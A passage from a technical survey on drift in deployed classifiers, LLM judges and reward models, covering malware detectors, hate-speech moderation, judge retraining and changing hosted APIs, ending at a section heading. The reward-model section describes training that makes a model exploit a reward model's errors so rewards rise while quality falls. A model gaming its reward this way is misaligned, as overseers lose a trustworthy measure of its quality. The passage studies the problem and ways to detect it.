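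Such a plan suits changes that the manufacturer can foresee, like a gradual shift in patients or a new scanner. It would have helped little in April 2020, because a plan for annual retraining would not have covered an emergency, and after three weeks of the pandemic a hospital would have had few reliable labels to retrain on.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI and asked for comments on monitoring after sale, among other topics. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, and that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. If another company supplies the foundation model and replaces it, the device's behaviour can change even though the manufacturer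 did nothing, just as a judge's scores can change when a provider updates the model behind an API.

### Malware detectors tested in time order

Malware classifiers face opponents who change their programs to avoid detection. By 2018, published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers were as high as 0.99. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that flawed tests had inflated these scores, and proposed three rules:

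1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Malware and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can succeed by recognising the newer features of the Android system rather than the malware.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be realistic, which they took to be about 10% for Android.

TESSERACT re-evaluated two well-known malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. The table gives their F1 scores for malware. The share of malware is the same in training and testing.

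| Test | Malware share | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits of all three years | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The first two rows show the effect of time. As with the monthly insults in the earlier example, a random split usually puts some members of each malware family (a group of closely related programs) into the training set, but new families appear in deployment. The last row shows how an unrealistic class share can hide the problem completely. When 90% of apps are malware, a program that flags every app has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 0.95.

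Pendlebury and colleagues kept the malware share between 8% and 12% every month, so label shift cannot explain the drop from the first row to the second. The inputs certainly changed. P(y|x) may have changed too, if features that once indicated harmless apps became common in malware, but the test does not separate the effects of the two changes.

To summarise performance over N periods, they introduced the area under time:

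AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Here f(k) is a score such as F1 in period k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months give an AUT of 0.7. Over the 24 test months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN, although DREBIN was better in the first few months. An operator who retrains every quarter might therefore prefer DREBIN. AUT alone does not reveal such an early advantage, since scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would also give 0.7.

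Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) cover a much longer period in *LAMDA*, a later benchmark of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping the last month of each year for testing. The results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, were as follows.

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
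|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The F1 scores are hard to interpret because class shares also changed. The collection has 41,648 malicious apps from 2022 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025, and F1 falls when malware becomes rarer even if the classifier works just as well. The averages also weight each year equally, regardless of its size. But the share of malware missed does not depend on how common malware is, so its rise from 1.7% to 64.1% is good evidence that the malware changed. The false-positive rate fell over the same period, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked apps would have thought the classifier was improving.

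The reference labels also changed, even though the files stayed the same. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, and as harmless if none did. When they checked again later, no program still flagged 2,985 of the 369,906 apps they had labeled as malware. Most of these apps dated from 2017 and 2018, and those from 2017 made up 5.2% of that year's malware. These revisions are far too small to account for the missed malware.

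These tests used archived data and models that nobody updated, so a security company that retrains every week could do much better. But *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, reports that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. Haque and colleagues tested CADE, a method for adapting to drift, which had an F1 score of 0.89 on an older dataset but only 0.44 on theirs. *McNdroid* (2026), another 12-year benchmark, also found that long-term change is difficult for adaptation methods. It lists changes in malware behaviour, in harmless apps and in the mix of malware families, so attackers are not the only source of change.

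### The claim that 91% of models degrade

The often repeated statistic that 91% of machine-learning models get worse over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which simulated deployments using historical data. None of the models was in actual use, and all predicted numbers rather than classes.

The 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the next day's closing prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four hospital facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. Vela and colleagues combined each dataset with four types of model: a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. This gave 128 combinations. Each simulation worked like this:

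1. Choose a random date and train the model on the year before it.
2. Measure the mean squared error on test data from that time.
3. Measure the error again on data from a random later date, without retraining.
4. Divide the later error by the earlier one.

The paper reports degradation in 91% of the combinations, or about 116, but doesn't say how large or lasting an increase in error had to be to count. Elsewhere it treats a model as accurate until its error doubles, but it doesn't say whether the 91% figure uses this threshold. The figure might include both a model whose error rose by 5% and one whose error tripled.

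The choice of data also limits what the figure can show. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and a single storm or market crash can affect many of them at once, so the 128 results are far from independent. Vela and colleagues also kept only datasets without abrupt changes or gaps, and only combinations of model and dataset that predicted well at first. These conditions are sensible for studying how models age, but deployed systems often don't meet them.

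Error can also be higher in a later period even if the model has not aged. If a stock rises from $100 to $200, an error of 1% grows from $1 to $2, and the squared error quadruples. If the models predicted raw prices, the error ratio would therefore be 4 with no loss of percentage accuracy, and a newly trained model would do no better. Training a new model on the later period, as Yao and colleagues did for *Wild-Time*, would distinguish aging from the effect of higher prices.

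Vela and colleagues conclude that temporal degradation is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not entirely explain. This can't be right if drift means any change in P(x, y), because a fixed model's expected error is an average over P(x, y) and stays the same unless that distribution changes. Their results do support the narrower claim that visible changes in the data poorly predict which models will fail. On one dataset, the linear model stayed accurate for years while the neural network began to fail after one year.

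Some errors also rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even for airport and hospital data with no obvious seasons. An annual check would miss this pattern because every check would fall at the same point in the cycle.

The study is a good reason to test models on later data before relying on them. It gives no estimate of the share of deployed systems that fail, and it did not include any LLMs.

### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

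In content moderation, the inputs and the labels can both change. People invent insults, old words take on new meanings, and users change their views of what is offensive. (Platforms also change their written rules.) Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models, from small open models to GPT-4o and two commercial moderation services, under such changes.

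Their first experiment used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that people had labelled as hateful or not. For each year they computed the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and then averaged over the years:

time-sensitive F1 = (1/T) × Σ F1ₜ

Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts over the period and better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o had the best score, 0.71, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations, such as reading "gammon" as ham after it became a political insult.

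But the share of hateful posts in the sample also changed, and the size of that change can be estimated from another model's results. FLAN-T5-small correctly flagged no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled every post harmless, its recall on harmless posts was 100% and its precision equalled their share of the sample, p, so its F1 score on them was 2p/(1 + p). This score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, implying that p rose from about 50% to 71%. GPT-4o's error rates for each year can then be calculated from these shares and its two F1 scores.

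| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of posts | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Implied recall | 81% | 81% |
| Implied false-positive rate | 31% | 36% |

GPT-4o found the same share of the hateful posts in both years. If its error rates had stayed as they were in 2017, the sample's new class shares alone would have lowered its F1 to 0.63, so label shift accounts for about four fifths of the apparent decline. The rest comes from more false alarms. Other models may have deteriorated more, but the yearly F1 scores can't show this unless the class shares are held constant.

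In the second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences in which a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", replaces another expression without changing the meaning. The correct label stays the same, so this is data drift by design. They measured how often a model changed its label between the two versions, and how often it followed the instructions for the original sentence but not for the new one.

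Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of them, and Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic text, changed its label for 2.9%. Four models never changed their label, but three of them gave every sentence the same label, and the fourth, DeepSeek LLM, often failed to follow the instructions. Replacing a word with a familiar synonym might also change some labels, so these rates are best read as upper limits on the effect of novelty.

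Newer training data did not reliably help. One group of models was trained on successive rounds of examples that people wrote to fool the previous version. The first-round model had a time-sensitive F1 of 0.60, and later models had 0.55 to 0.59.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues then ranked the models on four standard hate-speech benchmarks and compared these rankings with those from the two experiments. The rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

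| Static benchmark | Yearly posts | New words |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.19 |

All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. The results therefore don't support choosing a model by its static score, but they also don't show that models with high static scores do worse over time. The static benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.36 with each other, so some of the mismatch may come from differences in the kinds of text and abuse the benchmarks contain, rather than from their age.

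### New insults and old words with new meanings

A word list is easier to update than a model, but derogatory words that keep a harmless meaning complicate its use. "Snowflake", for example, is a political insult but still refers to snow. To help researchers study such words, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a lexicon in *HALTT* of 19 English terms with 117 harmless and derogatory senses.

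The word list started with 21,263 entries from nine existing lists of abusive words. To stay in the pool, a word needed both a derogatory and a neutral definition, and had to occur in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. An LLM was then given each word's definitions without the word itself, because models tend to treat a term that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. This reduced the pool from 2,503 words to 522, and further filtering and manual checks produced the final list.

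A sentence's correct label can change when one of these words changes meaning. "What a snowflake" might have been a harmless remark in 1950 and an insult in 2020, which is concept drift unless the date or the surrounding conversation is part of the input. *HALTT* can help researchers construct tests for such cases, but 19 words are too few to estimate how often they occur. The gap in the texts between 1964 and 2001 also makes many of the changes hard to date. Newspapers rarely printed insults, so a word may look newly offensive only because editors kept its older abusive uses out of print.

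Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, developed a method for finding new abusive words automatically. It begins with 749 known ones and works in three steps:

1. Represent every word in recent posts as a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.
2. Select words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with a known abusive word. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.)
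3. Have people check the candidates before adding them to the list.

The human check matters because people rejected 36% of the candidates. The updated list, combined with the language model BERT, classified most of the test datasets with up to 95% accuracy.

Ali and colleagues report that an older classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on newer posts, which they cite as evidence that updates are necessary. The two figures come from different collections, which may also differ in how the researchers sampled and labelled them, so the gap may not be due to drift alone.

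This method should work best for respellings and new slurs, which appear in the same contexts as the words they replace. It is less suited to words like "snowflake", which have common harmless uses. Ali and colleagues removed such words from their starting list because they would have led the method to other harmless words. The method would also miss the jibe that became abuse in the comment-filter example, since people used it the same way before and after.

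### When a scoring service changes

Researchers often use Perspective API to compare the toxicity of language models' outputs. Google retrains the service from time to time, so the same text can get a different score a year later. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues took the stored outputs of the models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models. When they rescored these outputs with a recent version of Perspective API, the ranking of the models changed.

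The texts were the same, so this was a judge change, as defined earlier. Such a change does the most damage when researchers compare scores copied from an old paper with new scores for their own system. Suppose an old model's outputs scored 0.30 when its developers published them and would score 0.25 today. A new model that scores 0.27 today looks less toxic than the old one, although the current version of the service rates it as more toxic. Rescoring all the outputs together avoids this error, if someone has kept the old outputs.

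The results for Perspective API in *Hatevolution* also apply only to the version that Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested. A later version might behave differently on the same posts.

### What the records leave out

Many operators never learn whether a prediction was right. A bank that blocks a payment can't observe whether the customer would have disputed it, and a site that deletes a comment can't observe how users would have reacted. If the operator retrains only on cases with known outcomes, the training data lack the cases that the old model scored as most suspicious.

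Malware labels have a similar gap. If a new malicious app escapes every antivirus program, the benchmark labels it harmless, and a classifier that also misses it is scored as correct. Antivirus programs often add detections later. When Haque and colleagues rechecked the malicious apps from 2013, 91% had more detections than in the original records. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset at 2016 because detections take about a year to stabilize. The most recent apps, which matter most to an operator, therefore have the least reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues also excluded apps flagged by only one to three antivirus programs, which made up about 13% of the archive and probably included many of the hardest cases.

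A model's own decisions can also alter the labels. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients who trigger a sepsis alert would become septic without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent half of these cases, the hospital records only 20. The alert's precision then appears to have fallen from 40% to 20% because the treatment it prompted was effective. A model retrained on these records would rate such patients as low risk and might stop raising alerts about them. If staff then stopped treating them early, 40 of every 100 would again become septic.

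Some evidence suggests that alerts affect outcomes. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. Any effect on outcomes also changes the labels available for retraining.

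People's judgements can change as well. Finlayson and colleagues cite a case in which radiologists relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms and became worse at finding disease. If a hospital used those radiologists' readings as reference labels, the labels would include some of the software's errors, and its measured accuracy would be too high. When a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, Finlayson and colleagues recommend running it at first without showing its output to staff. This keeps the model from influencing its own labels, but only until the hospital starts using it.

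The published cases are a selective sample. The Michigan alert is well known partly because people at the hospital wrote about it. Hospitals have little reason to publish a paper about a model that keeps working, and companies may have good reasons not to disclose that a classifier failed. To estimate how often deployed classifiers fail, researchers would have to choose a group of systems before knowing how they turned out and follow all of them, including those whose owners stop measuring accuracy or quietly switch them off.

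## Experiments on judges facing newer models and changed cases

An LLM judge can go out of date faster than most classifiers because developers keep replacing the systems it scores. A judge that was checked on last year's chatbots may now be scoring chatbots that make fewer and subtler mistakes. This change in the judge's inputs is data drift, as long as people would still give any particular answer the same score. In the experiments below, the judge changes only when the researchers retrain it or edit its prompt, so silent updates by a provider don't affect the results.

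Developers build judges in two main ways. A prompted judge is a general-purpose LLM given instructions, often with a scoring rubric and a few scored examples. A fine-tuned judge is usually a smaller model trained further on thousands of answers with known verdicts, which come from the models available at the time. A prompted judge depends on past answers less directly, because developers check it against human ratings of those answers.

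### Old judges and stronger answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well fine-tuned judges evaluate answers from newer models. They gave nine open models the olympiad-style mathematics problems in the DeepScaleR dataset. Four weak models solved 17–26% of the problems per attempt, and five strong models solved 42–50%. The strong models were mostly newer, and some were also much larger.

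Each test item was a problem with two answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so moving from weak to strong models is data drift by design. The judge saw the answers in both orders and scored a point only if it chose correctly each time, so random guessing would score 25%.

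The judges started from three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B). Singh and colleagues trained each on 70,000 pairs from weak models, and separately on 70,000 from strong models, using explanations and verdicts written by GPT-4o. They compared three training recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce explanations that reach the right verdict.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour an explanation with the right verdict over one with the wrong verdict.
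- The combined recipe does both at once.

Write J_weak for a judge trained on weak models' answers and Acc_strong for accuracy on strong models' answers. The main measures are:

- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

The table gives the results on DeepScaleR in percentage points.

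| Base model | Recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

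FutureProof is negative in every row, and Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older answers struggle with newer ones. But this measure compares accuracy on two different test sets. Both sets use the same problems, so harder questions can't be the cause, but strong models' answers may be harder to judge because their mistakes are probably less obvious.

The base models' scores before any fine-tuning suggest that difficulty explains most of the drop. They had never trained on weak models' judged answers, yet they also did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the fine-tuned judges. In other words, training on weak answers raised accuracy by about 19 points on both kinds of answer. (The comparison is rough, because the untrained judges were not far above chance and so had less accuracy to lose.)

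RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem by comparing two judges on the same strong answers. Retraining helped in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average. On weak answers, the retrained judges lost 1.1 points on average. They should have improved there too if the gain came from strong models' answers being better training material in general, rather than from drift. Matching the training answers to the answers under evaluation therefore seems to matter.

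Ministral-8B with the combined recipe had the largest gain, 7.6 points. (The paper's text attributes this gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the accuracies show that judge gained only 4.4 points.) Under all three recipes, an outdated Mistral-24B judge was more accurate on strong answers than an up-to-date Ministral-8B judge. A team with an old, small judge might therefore gain more from a better base model than from fresh training data.

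The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, which Singh and colleagues used with two of the base models. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

The experiment has only two groups of models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a judge loses per month. It also omits problems that a model always solved or always failed in 20 attempts, since those yield no pair of correct and incorrect answers. Deployed judges would encounter many of those problems.

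### New questions and cheaper updates

Users' questions change as well as the answers. To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new answers to problems from its training set and on answers to problems it had never seen:

QuestionGen = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions

QuestionGen was negative in 17 of 18 cases on DeepScaleR, averaging −4.9 points, with a low of −10.2 for Mistral-24B. Untrained judges' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points, so the unseen problems were not much harder. The trained judges must have learned some things specific to the training problems, such as their answers. A developer who tests a judge on new answers to training problems will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new problems.

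Retraining from scratch is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried training three of the old judges a little further on strong answers. They report that this nearly removed the advantage of full retraining for two of the three. Their accuracy figures on strong answers don't support that conclusion:

| Base model (DPO) | Old judge | Further training | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
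| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The near-zero values behind the paper's conclusion match how much the further-trained judges improved on the old judges, not how far they still fell short of the retrained ones. Further training also ran for only about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for full retraining. More steps might have closed the gap, but the reported results favour retraining from scratch.

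### Rewriting the prompt when the cases change

The owner of a prompted judge can update it by editing the prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues automated this in PromptOps, using their rated shop conversations. In each experiment, the judge, either GPT-5.4-nano or an open Gemma 4 model, went through a stream of 500 conversation turns and scored each one from 1 to 5. Its error was the average absolute difference between its score and the mean of three human ratings.

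They tested five methods of improving the prompt, alone and in sequence:

- GEPA asks an LLM to review the judge's past results and propose new prompts. It keeps candidates that do well on different subsets of the cases.
- SIMBA adds rules and scored examples step by step.
- Rubric Synthesis has a stronger model write twelve scoring rubrics, and keeps the best of these and the current one.
- Simulated annealing and the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) are two ways to search for the best set of scored examples to include.

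Updates took place after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The distribution of human scores changed abruptly after item 214, so the judge had to handle 51 new cases before the next update. Kleinkop and colleagues compared its error with that of the original, untouched prompt:

improvement = 100 × (untouched error − optimised error) / untouched error

The table shows median improvements for some of the methods. "Low–First" and "Split" are two of the three stream types, which differ in how the scores change.

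| Judge and method | Stream | Before the shift | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis | Low–First | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis | Split | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
| GPT, GEPA then TPE | Low–First | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma, SIMBA | Low–First | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gemma, TPE | Low–First | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

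Across all streams combined, each of the twelve combinations of judge and method lost some of its advantage over the untouched prompt just after the shift, and some runs did worse than that prompt. All twelve were ahead of it again by the end, though usually by less than before the shift. On the third type of stream, however, the GPT judge's advantage grew after the shift under every method.

A prompt can lose its advantage in this way if it has adapted to the earlier mix of scores. Suppose nearly every conversation so far has earned a 5. A rubric that pushes all scores upwards will then reduce the average error, but will increase it once conversations that deserve a 2 become common.

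In the worst case in the table, the judge's error was about twice that of the untouched prompt even after an update. The data used for updates may explain this. By default, each update drew on the cases since the previous update and compared candidate prompts on the batch before those. At item 265, half of the recent cases and all the cases used to compare candidates were from before the shift, so the method may have selected the candidate that best fitted the old mix. By item 417, all the recent cases were from after the shift.

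This experiment changes the mix of conversations but keeps each conversation's original human rating. It therefore tests adaptation to new mixes of cases, not to a new rating standard. If the human standard had changed, prompts that followed the old standard would have scored better against the stored ratings, just as outdated labels in a replay buffer cause a classifier to make errors.

### Updating on a schedule or after errors

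Kleinkop and colleagues also tried updating the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 ratings reached a threshold. After each update, the count started again. They tested this rule on the Low–First streams with the GPT judge and obtained these errors over the whole stream:

| When to update | GEPA | Rubric Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.4 over 20 ratings | 0.49 | 0.47 |
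| Error of 0.6 over 20 ratings | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over 50 ratings | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Error of 0.6 over 50 ratings | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Error-triggered updates did at least as well as the schedule in seven of the eight comparisons. (The paper's main results list GEPA's error on the fixed schedule as 0.55, which would make its gains smaller.) Dasari, by contrast, found that scheduled retraining worked best, but gave every policy the same number of retrainings. Here, the schedule allowed six updates, while a 20-rating window allowed up to 25. The judge's average error was above 0.4 under the most sensitive rule, so that rule probably triggered updates almost as often as it could. Its success may reflect more frequent updates rather than better timing. A schedule that updated every 20 ratings would have been a fairer comparison.

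Every update also relied on three people rating every turn immediately, which Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Fewer ratings would delay each update, and using single ratings instead of averages of three would make the error estimate noisier.

The best prompt-improvement method depended on the judge. In an initial test without a shift, only two of the 23 configurations offered a good trade-off between error and computing cost for both judges. A team that replaces its judge model may therefore need to choose its method again.

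### Answers and systems that are close in quality

Prompted judges can also have trouble with answers from a new source. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini graded solutions written by people and by LLMs. It passed a formal test for replacing a human grader on the human-written solutions but failed it on the LLM-written ones. Its correlation with human grades on whether the legal result was correct fell from 0.76 for human-written solutions to 0.62 for LLM-written ones. There were too few human graders to establish the difference statistically.

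A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the judge makes larger errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that reliability depends partly on how much the answers differ in quality:

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If answer quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. If new models' answers vary less in quality, with a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability falls to 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5, even though the judge is as accurate as before. The judge's owner can check whether the judge itself does worse on the new answers by using reference labels to compare how often it accepts bad answers and rejects good ones in the old and new sets.

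Similar systems are also harder to rank. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, compared automatic rankings of chatbots with a ranking based on human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. They used Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a widely used LLM-judged benchmark, τ was 0.87 over all pairs of chatbots but only 0.20 over pairs whose scores were within two points of each other. This means the benchmark agreed with the human ranking on about 93% of all pairs and 60% of the close pairs, where chance agreement is 50%. Two points is also the typical improvement that researchers report on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, τ fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.21 over close pairs.

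Some of this decline is unavoidable, because human votes also rank nearly equal chatbots unreliably. But a developer who compares this month's chatbot with last month's usually has two similar systems. A validation study showing that a judge can separate good chatbots from poor ones provides little evidence of its accuracy in that comparison.

Random variation in the judge makes such comparisons even harder. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran the same judge ten times on the same 200 items per task. The resulting uncertainty in average scores was about as large as the usual gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

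An LLM-judged benchmark can also become outdated as new systems surpass the model it compares them with. AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers a system's answers to those of one fixed reference model. If two new systems beat the reference on 98% and 99% of the 805 prompts, their win counts differ by only about eight. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reconsidering the reference as new models appear, but they found no simple rule for choosing one. The average τ for pairs within two points was at most 0.14, whether the reference was strong or weak.

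WildBench, a similar benchmark, averages results from three references of different strengths. For pairs of chatbots within two points of each other, its τ was 0.46, while each reference alone gave zero or less. This is encouraging, but with only 21 chatbots there were few close pairs, and using three references tripled the number of comparisons. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references, the rankings did not consistently improve.

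### Reward models that change their own inputs

A reward model is a judge whose scores guide the training of another model. Usually, people choose between pairs of answers from an initial model, and developers fit the reward model to those choices. They then train the initial model to produce answers that earn higher rewards. As the answers change, they become less like the ones the reward model learned from. This feedback-driven data drift can occur within a single training run.

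The training also tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Rewards then keep rising while quality, as people would judge it, stops improving or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treated overoptimisation as a problem for importance weighting. They refitted the reward model to the original human choices, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current model would be more likely to produce. For a prompt with answers a and b, the weight is:

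w = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

Here π_now(a) and π_old(a) are the probabilities that the current and initial models, respectively, give answer a. As with other importance weights, the formula needs no new labels but assumes that people's preferences stay the same.

The developers can calculate these probabilities directly, whereas the operator of a comment filter has to estimate how common each kind of comment has become. But the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so the weights vary enormously. To limit this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one billion into 1.02.

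The experiments tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. A small language model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, and 73.6% when the reward model was refitted twice during training. For a second language model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points.

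Most of the improvement may come from a different part of the method. Standard training penalises a model for moving away from its initial version, whereas Ackermann and colleagues penalised it for moving away from its most recent version. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The rest of the method, including the refitted reward model, therefore added about a third of the total gain. Since the weights were so close to equal, it would not be surprising if reweighting contributed only modestly.

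Another approach is to give the reward model new training data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the language model and the reward model, training the reward model on comparisons between the language model's outputs before and after an update. Using only other self-generated data instead lowered the language model's scores by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. The reward model's test scores barely changed, so a standard test of the reward model would have missed a difference that mattered for training.

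Reward models don't always fail under such drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, froze it and used it to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. An answer key gave the true correctness of all 25,600 answers in each training run. The reward's predicted probabilities of correctness had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same base model. The average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy, so there was no sign of overoptimisation. The experiment trained only this one model, on questions with definite answers, and longer training or a more capable model might have exposed weaknesses in the reward.

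Most chatbot conversations have no answer key, and a rising reward can mean either that the answers are improving or that the model is getting better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for answers that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks, and testing the trained model with something other than the reward model that trained it.

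## Telling a changed judge from a changed product

In the shop example, the judge's average score for the chatbot's replies fell from 4.2 to 3.9. The scores alone can't show whether the chatbot got worse or the judge became stricter. A shop that uses a judge through an API may not know that the judge has changed.

### Hosted models that change under one name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

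Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version of the study, argued that only its behaviour had changed. The first version had tested the models only on primes. The response added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite.

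Chen and colleagues' revised study includes composites and still finds a drop, probably because its composites are easier than those in the response. The response used products of two primes above 30, whereas the revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. A model that answers "prime" unless it notices an obvious factor would do well on the revised study's composites and badly on the response's.

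The objection is stronger for the programming test. The June GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, 70% of its programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou says it is very difficult to tell in general whether either model got better or worse.

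A change in a judge's behaviour can cause trouble even when its assessments are as good as before. For example, if a new version puts extra text around its scores, the program that reads them may fail. Averages can also hide much of the change. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but 12% of its answers changed.

### A second monitor for the judge

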